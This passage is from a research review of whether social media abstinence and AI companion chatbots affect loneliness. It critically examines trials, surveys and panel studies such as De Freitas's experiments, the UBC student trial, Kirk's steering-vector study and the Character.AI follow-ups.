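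The payment offered in these trials affects who takes part. Half of those asked in 2018 wanted at least $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, and almost a fifth wanted more than $500. The trial included only people who would accept less than $102, so it excluded those who valued Facebook most, perhaps including some who relied on it for company. In 2020, fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. The money itself probably didn't make participants much happier, because in the 2018 sample an extra $10,000 of yearly income was associated with only 0.027 standard deviations higher well-being.

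A few weeks may also be too short to revive lapsed friendships. The text messages from 2018 showed no sign that the benefit grew over four weeks, but mood in the phone-blocking trial kept improving over two. In a German trial, people who used their phones an hour less each day for a week were still doing better four months later, and better than those who had given them up entirely. That trial measured life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, but not loneliness.

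Among these trials, only Hunt's and the 2018 Facebook trial measured loneliness. Measures of depression and anxiety can't replace it, since someone can be less anxious without an intrusive news feed and still have nobody to eat with. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 SD effect on loneliness, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group, or perhaps half as many if researchers adjusted for each person's loneliness score from before the trial. By that standard, the 2018 trial was just about large enough, and Hunt's had roughly a tenth of the people it needed.

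## Do AI companions relieve loneliness in experiments?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. In one respect, its effects are easier to test than those of social media. The Facebook and Instagram trials took the platforms away from people who had built habits and friendships around them, whereas researchers can give daily chatbot conversations to a random half of a group of people who have never wanted them.

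### How many people use AI for company

Far more people have tried AI for company than use it regularly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British population, before starting the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those users, 68% had turned to a general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% to a product designed for companionship. The odds of having used AI in this way were about twice as high for a 20-year-old as for a 60-year-old.

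Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because their questions are broader. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, from the spring of 2025. Of these, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day. Only a third used them for social purposes such as friendship, romance, emotional support or practising conversation. A third had also chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation, although the figure doesn't show whether a suitable person was available.

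According to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 in a US and UK survey had some experience using chatbots for companionship. But fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, the highest share of any age group.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that 19.5% of app store reviews for Replika, a popular companion app, mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of those for ChatGPT. Reviewers who mentioned loneliness also gave higher ratings. The apps may have helped them, but people who were disappointed may have left without writing a review.

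Using a chatbot for company a few times a year can't replace many evenings with friends. The claim that AI replaces time with people therefore mainly concerns the small minority who use it for company daily, but most of the experiments recruited from the general public or from students.

### Relief within fifteen minutes

Researchers tried to comfort people with chatbots before language models could hold a free conversation. In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020), 128 people created a profile on a mock social network, where they received one "like" while everyone else received about four. Half then discussed the experience with Rose, an animated figure that spoke sympathetic lines while participants mostly picked their replies from menus. The other half answered questions and received only acknowledgements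 such as "Thank you for your feedback". The people who talked to Rose were in a better mood afterwards than the comparison group. But the experiment did not measure loneliness, and receiving impersonal replies right after being excluded may have made the comparison group feel worse.

De Freitas and colleagues ran the best-known experiments with modern chatbots, which the *Journal of Consumer Research* later published as *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). In one, people recruited from a website for paid online tasks spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their current loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

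| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Texting a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Texting another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing, without any device | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

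De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion relieved loneliness as well as a person did and better than YouTube videos did. But the person was a stranger from the same website, and the groups were small. The published averages and test results are consistent with the companion being anywhere from about 7 points worse than the stranger to 6 points better. It did better than YouTube by 3.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The fall in loneliness was statistically significant with the companion and just short of significance with YouTube, but that does not show that the two differ. The clearest result is that talking to a chatbot left people less lonely than sitting alone with their thoughts, which made them lonelier.

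The team also excluded about half of its 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly on one confusing question, though the results held when it included them. The large fall in loneliness among people who believed the chatbot was a person proves little. Only 37% of the people the study tried to deceive believed this, and the analysis left out the rest. Those who remained were lonelier at the start than any other group, so their loneliness had more room to fall.

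A second experiment repeated the conversation every day for a week. Of the people who completed it, 314 talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, and 362 only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a chat. The drop was largest on the first day, then smaller and about the same size on each later day.

The relief seems to have worn off before the next chat. Across the week, chatbot users averaged 36.6 before each conversation. The comparison group scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days, so the chatbot users were no less lonely when they came back. The team's statistical model also implies that chatbot users' scores before each chat fell by about 1.4 points a day, as the comparison group's scores did. De Freitas has since described the benefit as acute rather than durable. The marketing scholar Hermann, whom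 Schoenberger quotes, likewise calls it "momentary relief from loneliness", but calls the evidence for it rigorous.

### Feeling heard

To find out what produced the relief, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,381 people each use one of three GPT-4 chatbots for 15 minutes. The first, a companion called Jessie, was instructed to be caring and friendly. The second was a formal assistant that could discuss many topics but offered no emotional responses. The third could help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the third chatbot.

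Participants also rated how heard they felt, meaning that the chatbot seemed to receive what they said with attention, empathy and respect. The companion averaged 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of the companion's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant. Ratings of how competently each chatbot handled the conversation mattered less.

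Random assignment supports part of this explanation, because the same model relieved more loneliness when it had a caring manner. The evidence about feeling heard is only correlational, since people rated their loneliness and the chatbot's listening in the same sitting, and those in a better mood may have judged the chatbot more generously. If feeling cared for is the decisive part of belonging, as Baumeister and Leary suspected, a chatbot with a caring manner should also reduce loneliness over a longer period.

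### A chatbot against a fellow student

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues tested this with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in on the student. Another group texted a randomly assigned fellow first-year student, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Everyone completed the UCLA scale at the start and on day 15.

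Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% among those who texted Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It also fell by about 2% among those who kept the journal. Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) reports that the average student rarely felt isolated at the start, which suggests an average score near 2 on the scale from 1 to 4. If so, a 9% fall is about 0.2 points, similar to the fall among the Arizona students who posted more on Facebook for a week.

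Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, but this short-term relief did not lead to less loneliness two weeks later.

The researchers found more empathy in Sam's messages than in the students', so a lack of sympathy can't explain the difference. Both kinds of pair exchanged eight to ten messages a day, but students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it to feel that they matter. The trial can't confirm this because it did not vary how much support students gave.

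Another possibility is that texting a fellow student helped because that student might become a friend. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end, and a classmate can invite someone to a study group or a party. If so, the texting reduced loneliness partly because it could lead to contact in person, as the stimulation hypothesis would predict.

Critics have two main objections to the comparison. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have built some trust. De Freitas also points out that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Kirk's trial weakens the second objection, because randomly giving some participants an AI with access to their previous chats made no difference to their emotional or social health. The laboratory meeting is a more serious problem for the claim that people beat chatbots,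 but it doesn't affect the finding that Sam did no better than a journal. However, the trial of Sam had about 100 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

### Does a warmer chatbot help more?

Kirk's trial tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects users over a month. The team identified a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3.1, an openly available model, associated with relationship-seeking behaviour. Adding this pattern made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could vary the amount precisely, and participants could not undo the change by telling the model to behave differently.

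Each of the 2,028 adults used one of five versions of the AI, from the coldest to the warmest, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others British policy debates. The team combined questionnaires on loneliness and social contacts into one score for social health. After a month, people with the warmer versions scored 0.04 SD better than people with the colder ones, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. Any benefit from warmth over a month is therefore unlikely to exceed a tenth of an SD.

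The warmer versions did improve people's mood more after each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. Participants found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Feelings of being understood and connected, which closely resemble feeling heard, declined by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. So even if AI companions relieve loneliness by making people feel heard, the effect may weaken as the novelty fades.

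Participants meanwhile grew more attached to the AI. They became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, especially with the warmer versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the AI more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern.

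Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. The team also rated 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was more than halfway from Llama's default warmth to the level that produced the most attachment. People who use only AI assistants are therefore likely to encounter some of the behaviour the trial examined.

Everyone in the main comparison talked to an AI for a month, so the trial measured the effect of warmth, not the effect of having an AI to talk to. The researchers also recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they did not randomly assign people between the two studies, which makes that comparison weaker. People who discussed politics for a month ended with slightly better emotional health than those who had one conversation. For people who discussed their feelings, the month seems to have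 had no detectable benefit, even though their mood was better right after each session.

### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested a commercial companion more directly in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished took part on more than six days a week on average.

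The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or in loneliness, which participants reported on the 20-item UCLA scale at four points. The only significant difference over time was that Replika users had a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial rules out a large effect on loneliness but could have missed a modest increase or decrease.

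Participants' own accounts were more positive than their scores. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their social life and relationships (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day), but they did not score better on the social health questionnaire. Asking users whether a companion has helped them, as interviews and app reviews do, can therefore make it seem much more helpful than measuring how they are doing.

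Four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept chatting, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. This is evidence against companions being generally habit-forming. The result is less reassuring about people who seek companions out, because only six of the 65 Replika users were still chatting regularly, which is too few to study.

### Why heavy use within a trial is not a randomised result

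Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a larger trial with a much more worrying headline. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three formats (typing, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice).

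The differences between the conditions were tiny. After adjusting for time spent chatting, people who used either voice were less lonely at the end than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People who received personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own. Loneliness scores had an SD of 0.77 at the start, so these differences are about 0.05 SD or less. Overall, participants became very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with people, but everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

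The finding that 404 Media quotes is about heavy use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, after adjusting for their scores at the start. Guingrich and Graziano point out that these links were small too. The links also don't come from the randomisation, because the researchers assigned only the format and topics. Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

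Comparing heavy users of a chatbot with light users can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Researchers give it to 200 people and give nothing to 200 others, all equally lonely at the start. Over the next month, 40 people in each group lose a partner or fall out with a close friend, and their loneliness rises by 10 points on the UCLA scale. The 40 in the chatbot group begin talking to it for 15 minutes a day, while the other 160 stick to five. At the end, the heavy users are 10 points lonelier than the light users, though the chatbot didn't cause the difference. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't help, because everyone started out the same. Comparing the whole groups correctly shows no effect, since average loneliness has risen by two points in both.

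The error could also run the other way. If cheerful, curious people talked to a chatbot the most, a harmful chatbot could look harmless.

Differences in time spent also complicate the comparison between voice and text. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed did so for 4.4 minutes. Adjusting for time therefore compares a typical voice user with someone who typed more than usual. If people who choose to spend more time tend to be lonelier for other reasons, typing will look worse than it is. Comparing the groups without adjusting for time would keep the benefit of random assignment. To learn whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign the time as well, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for forty.

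### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Time with AI | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | Lower straight after the chat, about as much as with a stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 15 minutes a day | Answering questions only | Lower after each chat, with no sign that the relief lasted until the next day |
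| Li and colleagues | Two weeks of daily texting | A fellow student or a journal | No better than the journal, and worse than the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 5 minutes or more a day for four weeks | Other formats and topics | Differences of about 0.05 SD or less |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | No detectable difference in social health |

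The experiments contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt at that moment, minutes after a friendly conversation. The longer trials used questionnaires about how often people feel lonely or lack companionship, and one pleasant chat would hardly change those answers. Dunn's earlier research also found that people feel connected straight after talking to a chatbot. She told the Association for Psychological Science that this immediate effect is easy to test, but that researchers can learn little from it about the long term.

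The choice of comparison group matters nearly as much. Sitting without a phone for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so almost any activity would have seemed to relieve loneliness by comparison. A journal or a word game gives people a daily routine and something to do, and may make them feel that the researchers are interested in them. In the one-week experiment, loneliness fell even among people who only answered questions.

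Trials that compare a companion with no activity tend to find a benefit. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students with a companion designed to promote wellness became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university. In a trial of Replika that PsyPost describes, students who used the app reported less loneliness and more confidence in social situations. But they probably knew they were in the group that was supposed to improve, so their hopes may have affected their answers, as in the trials of giving up social media. Comparing a companion with another activity reduces this problem if participants expect both to help.

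For the displacement claim, the most relevant comparison is with what each person would otherwise have done. Li's results suggest that talking to a chatbot is worse for a student than texting a classmate, while Guingrich and Graziano's results suggest that choosing the chatbot over Wordle makes little difference to loneliness.

The participants were also mostly new to AI companions. In Fang's trial, 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and in the others researchers assigned people a chatbot, a schedule and sometimes a topic. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year may get more out of it, or may have more to lose, but only surveys have followed users for that long. De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. But a survey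 of current users leaves out everyone who tried the app and gave up, as the trials suggest most people do.

Finally, few participants were very lonely. Li's team recruited first-semester students because the move to university puts people at risk of loneliness, but most were not severely lonely. Fang's participants averaged 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, and Kirk's sample resembled the British public. A chatbot can relieve little loneliness in people who are rarely lonely, so an average effect close to zero could hide a benefit or harm for a minority. Guingrich and Graziano separately examined the 31 Replika users with more loneliness, lower self-esteem and more mental health problems. These users did not report larger effects on their social lives than others did, but a group of 31 is too small to rule out a difference. Dunn told UBC that students have many chances to meet people, and that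 AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

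## Are people who use AI companions for months lonelier?

The trials that gave people a chatbot lasted only weeks, and most participants had never wanted a companion. Researchers have used surveys and users' online posts to study people who chose a companion themselves and kept it for months. People who turn to AI for company tend to be lonelier or less happy than others, but it is much less clear how much of that difference existed before they started using it.

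### Companionship and confiding on Character.AI

On Character.AI, people chat with invented characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Half had used it for over a year. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

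The team measured well-being by averaging six answers, each on a scale from 1 to 7, about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, support from others, belonging and loneliness. A low score can therefore come from a bad mood as easily as from loneliness. Participants also reported how intensively they used the platform, how comfortable they felt telling characters personal things, and how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters.

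The share of people who use Character.AI for company depends heavily on how it is measured. When participants had to pick one main purpose, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their relationship with their most-used character in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

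The donated histories contain 4,664 conversations and 464,687 messages. Donors exported them with a browser extension that let them remove sensitive passages first. One AI model summarised each conversation and another sorted the summaries by purpose. Human checkers agreed with the sorting 93% of the time. Chat logs don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit, but they don't show whether a user was speaking as themselves. About 80% of the conversations included what the team called emotional and social support. In one example from the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a user wants the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy character than a person describing their own troubles.

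Well-being was about 0.27 points higher on the seven-point scale for each SD increase in how intensively people used the platform. The intensity score includes pride in using chatbots and regret if they disappeared, so it partly measures how much people enjoy them. At the same intensity, people who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than other users, roughly a third of an SD. The gap was 0.32 points when the researchers classified people by their own descriptions of the relationship. The survey included only Character.AI users, so these figures don't show whether users are worse off than people who have never tried it.

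The gap was wider among people who confided more. At an average level of disclosure, people who came mainly for companionship scored 0.28 points lower than other users. At one standard deviation above average, they scored 0.66 points lower, and at one standard deviation below, they scored 0.10 points higher. The gap was also wider among more intensive users. But both patterns depend on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose, and neither was statistically significant when the team used people's own descriptions instead.

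Confiding in another person usually goes with better well-being, but confiding in a chatbot shows the opposite pattern. This may be because of what people confided. Of the conversations in which donors disclosed the most, about 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People who bring such problems to a chatbot are likely to have low well-being whatever it replies.

People with few confidants were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship and more willing to share personal matters with the characters. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that heavy use went with poor well-being among people with small networks, especially if they used it for company. The published analysis doesn't support this. The gap in well-being between companionship users and others did not vary significantly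 with the number of confidants people had. It differed by an estimated 0.07 points for each standard deviation of network size, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.28.

The link between heavier use in general and higher well-being was stronger among people with small networks. One SD of extra intensity went with 0.36 points higher well-being for people whose network was one SD smaller than average, but only 0.14 points for people whose network was one SD larger. Heavy users with few confidants scored above light users with equally few, but still below the average participant, because having few confidants goes with much lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit of having friends, but the figures fit equally well with chatbots helping people who have few friends. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness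 among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found less loneliness among people who used AI for company, particularly those with few human ties.

Yutong Zhang told Stanford HAI that AI companionship is like a "social snack", a short-term fix that does little for long-term well-being. Some users' accounts fit this description. Asked about harms in the survey, one person wrote that they no longer talked to their husband, and another that they had stopped making friends and become very lonely. Asked about benefits, others said that practising with characters had made them better at talking to people. A single survey can't show whether the companionship use or the low well-being came first.

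### What people write before and after they start

Comparing the same people before and after they start using a companion shows more clearly what changes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues did this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). They matched companion users with similar people who didn't use companions, and compared how each group's language changed. The results were mixed, but companion users came to express more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts than their matches did.

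Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of companion users' posts mention loneliness before they start and 7% do afterwards, while the share among their matches rises from 4% to 5%. The users' share rose by 3 percentage points, but 1 point of that would probably have happened anyway, so researchers attribute the other 2 to the companion. Subtracting the matches' increase removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups and of anything that affects both equally, such as a gloomy winter.

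The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the companion. That is doubtful if many people download a companion just after a loss such as a breakup, because matching people on their earlier posts can't account for the loss.

Changes in people's language may also reflect changes in what they express rather than in what they feel. Someone who has spent weeks confiding in a chatbot may find it easier to write "I'm lonely" in public, and someone who joins a forum for Replika users will find other people discussing loneliness there. Software that detects such language can't tell whether a person has become lonelier or more open about it. It also misses people who stop posting, whether because they are out with friends or because they have withdrawn further. Yuan and colleagues also conducted 15 interviews, which can show how some users understand the relationship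 but are too few to show how common any experience is.

### Does loneliness lead to the chatbot, or the chatbot to loneliness?

Researchers can better tell whether using AI companions leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to using them by asking a broad group of people the same questions several times. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, that their average age was 40, and that 979 of them completed all four surveys.

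Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% had done so. Participants also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt and a broader set of questions about how socially connected they were.

A panel model tests whether chatbot use leads to isolation by comparing people who were equally isolated in January but used chatbots by different amounts, and checking who is more isolated in May. It tests the reverse by comparing people who used chatbots equally in January but differed in isolation, and checking who uses them more in May. In an invented example, Ana and Ben both rate their isolation as 4 out of 7 in January, but only Ana talks to a chatbot. If people like Ana average 4.3 in May and people like Ben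 average 4.1, the model links chatbot use to an extra 0.2 points of isolation. Stricter versions also separate each person's usual level from changes around it, as in the Dutch study of older internet users.

People who felt more emotionally isolated made more social use of chatbots four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. People who felt less socially connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

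Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that connection is more stable than isolation because it is closer to a person's self-image, and that the researchers would expect any changes to be fairly subtle. Chatbots could plausibly affect how isolated someone has felt lately without changing whether they see themselves as a person with friends.

The effect could also come from noise in answers to a single question. Suppose two people both rate their isolation as 4 in January, but one of them is usually a 5 and was having a good week. That person is more likely to use a chatbot and more likely to answer 5 in May. The chatbot would then seem to have made them more isolated, when they had only returned to normal. A broader measure averages out some of this noise, so the effect could appear with one question and disappear with several.

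Folk and Dunn also recorded major events, including house moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. People felt less connected four months after a breakup, but neither they nor people who had been through the other events used chatbots more. This makes it less likely that sudden upheavals explain the results, but a slower change still could. For example, someone whose closest friendship is weakening may turn to a chatbot in spring and feel the full loss only in autumn.

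The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse, because it holds for both measures. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and caution against firm conclusions. In the doctoral dissertation *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection?*, Folk (2025) likens AI companions to "social junk food" that satisfies people briefly but reduces their long-term fulfilment. Folk and Dunn suspect that easy exchanges with AI replace more rewarding ones with people. Questions about isolation and connection can't test this, because someone can feel more isolated while seeing their friends as often as before.

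### Less time with people, and lower well-being

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the earlier Character.AI survey, did ask about time with people. It surveyed 1,182 of the platform's users between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them again about a year later. Many of these users probably took part in the earlier study too, since the team recruited them in the same way and their average answers were almost identical. The follow-up therefore adds a later measurement but little independent confirmation.

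Most people who returned for the second survey were still chatting with the characters. Of these 331 people, 173 had described the relationship as some form of companionship in the first survey, and 217 did in the second. People who used the platform more intensively at the start were more likely to use it for company a year later, even after adjusting for whether companionship had been their main purpose. Some users therefore seem to come for entertainment or help and later use it for companionship.

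Among people who started with the same well-being, those who were using Character.AI more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being by then (−0.08 SD for each SD of intensity). How intensively they had used it a year earlier made no significant further difference.

The displacement claim needs two further links, one from chatbot use to time with people and one from time with people to well-being. The second survey asked how much time participants had spent interacting with others in person each day over the past week. The calculation for intensity of use goes as follows:

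1. People whose use was one SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person.
2. Among people with the same chatbot use and the same initial well-being, those who spent one SD more time with others had 0.14 SD higher well-being.
3. One SD more intensive use therefore goes with −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024 SD of well-being by way of lost time with people, or about −0.02.

The researchers repeated the calculation for companionship use, as people described it themselves, and for self-disclosure. The last column shows the link with well-being that remained after they accounted for time with people.

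| Type of engagement | Link with time in person | Link from time in person to well-being | Indirect effect | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.024 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.021 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.023 | −0.05 |

All three indirect effects are statistically significant but tiny. An effect of 0.024 SD is about 0.03 points on the well-being scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Changing one of the six answers by a single step moves a participant's score by 0.17 points, five times as much.

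Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that less time in person explains a minority of the link between engaged use and lower well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. For intensity, the indirect effect through time with people is −0.024 and the remaining link is −0.06, so time with people accounts for about 29% of the total of −0.084. The remaining link was not statistically significant, but this means only that the study could not distinguish it from zero. The estimate is still more than twice as large as the indirect effect.

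### How far the follow-up supports displacement

The survey is the most direct evidence that long-term users of AI companions see less of other people, but the researchers asked about time in person only in the second survey, so they don't know whether anyone's social life had shrunk. The figure of −0.17 shows that intensive users had less company in the week they were asked. Some may always have had little company, which may be why they used the platform so much.

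Adjusting for well-being a year earlier does not solve this, because the model makes that adjustment only when predicting later well-being, not time with people. Someone who starts working from home, for example, sees fewer colleagues and has more chances to chat during the day. The survey counted colleagues as company, so this person would look like a case of displacement, although working from home caused both changes. Reverse causation could also affect the link between time in person and well-being, since people who become depressed during the year often stop going out.

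The question about time in person was also coarse. Participants chose one of six answers, from less than 10 minutes a day to more than three hours. Someone who lives with family or works in a busy shop would give the top answer whether they spent four hours a day with people or ten, so the survey would miss a drop from ten hours to four. Participants reported their time on Character.AI on the same scale, and the average answer fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes" a day. At that level of use, the chatbot would take little time from a typical user's friends, even if every minute on it would otherwise have been spent with them.

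Of the 439 people in the follow-up, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and the researchers coded their engagement as zero. This is reasonable for people who had given up chatbots, but wrong for anyone who had moved to another app. It also gives former users an outsized influence on the results, because current users rated their self-disclosure from 1 to 7, so a quarter of the sample had a score lower than any current user could give.

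The team therefore repeated the analysis with only the 331 people who were still chatting. The link between intensity and time in person hardly changed (−0.16), while the links between time in person and both companionship use and self-disclosure weakened to −0.11. The indirect effects through time in person stayed at about −0.02, so the main result does not depend on how the researchers treated former users. But the direct link between intensity and well-being grew to −0.11, so time with people accounts for only about a sixth of the total link.

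Only 37% of the original participants came back, mainly because about 60% had left Prolific, the website through which the team recruited. More than nine in ten of the roughly 480 people the team could still reach answered. At the time of the first survey, those who returned already used Character.AI less intensively, had lower well-being and were more often single than those who did not. Comparing the averages of the two surveys is therefore misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among all participants in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned for the second. Because less satisfied participants were more likely to return, this difference could be mistaken for a decline caused by a year of chatting.

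To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used each person's first answers and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific to estimate their chance of returning, then included that estimate in their models. This corrects for dropout only to the extent that those data reflect people's reasons for leaving. Someone who dropped out because they had found new friends, or had become too depressed to fill in surveys, may have looked like everyone else a year earlier.

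The timing of the link also raises doubts about a slow, cumulative harm. The researchers tested how the results would change if they replaced use at the second survey with a mixture of use from both surveys. The link between use and well-being stayed negative, which they take as a sign that it is robust, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier use. If months of companionship gradually lowered people's well-being, earlier use should matter a good deal. The pattern fits better with a link between how people feel and how much they are chatting at the time, although two surveys a year apart can't rule out harm that builds up and fades within a few months.

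Zhang and colleagues also point out that a survey of users misses some of the possible harm. If someone spends an evening with an AI companion instead of with their sister, the sister loses an evening of company too, but the survey doesn't include her. Messaging at least gives a second person some attention. To detect such losses, researchers would also have to survey users' friends and relatives, and ask everyone how much time they spent together before the user started using the chatbot.

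## Does talking to an AI weaken the wish for human company?

Heavy users of Character.AI spend somewhat less time with people, but the survey that found this doesn't show why. Chatting may take up time they would otherwise spend with people. The AI would be a substitute in a stronger sense if talking to it reduced their wish for human company.

Talking to an AI could weaken the wish for human company by meeting part of the need to belong, so the urge to see someone fades, as a snack spoils the appetite for dinner. It could also leave that need as strong but make friends seem harder work by comparison, since a chatbot is never tired, late or distracted. Using an AI for practice would have the opposite effect, because someone who has rehearsed an awkward conversation with it may find it easier to approach the person concerned.

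### A virtual agent that responds

Psychologists were testing whether artificial company could ease the wish for human company before language models could hold a free conversation. Krämer, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *Social snacking with a virtual agent*, had 79 people interact with a computer-generated character. The character's body language responded to some participants but not to others. The responsive character made people less willing to take part in social activities afterwards, but only if they had a strong need to belong.

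The need to belong here means a lasting personality trait, which can be as strong in a person with many friends as in a lonely one. People who score high on it want acceptance more than most, so their desire for company had the most room to fall, which fits the idea that the character relieved it. But participants who met the responsive character did not, on the whole, feel more rapport or connection with it, so it is unclear what would have satisfied them. The effect was also limited to one personality group in a sample of 79, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on it, as the failed replication of the comfort food experiment showed.

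Krämer's team measured willingness with a 13-item scale that covers both desires ("Now I feel like texting my friends") and plans ("I am going to text my friends today"). They did not check whether anyone sent a text.

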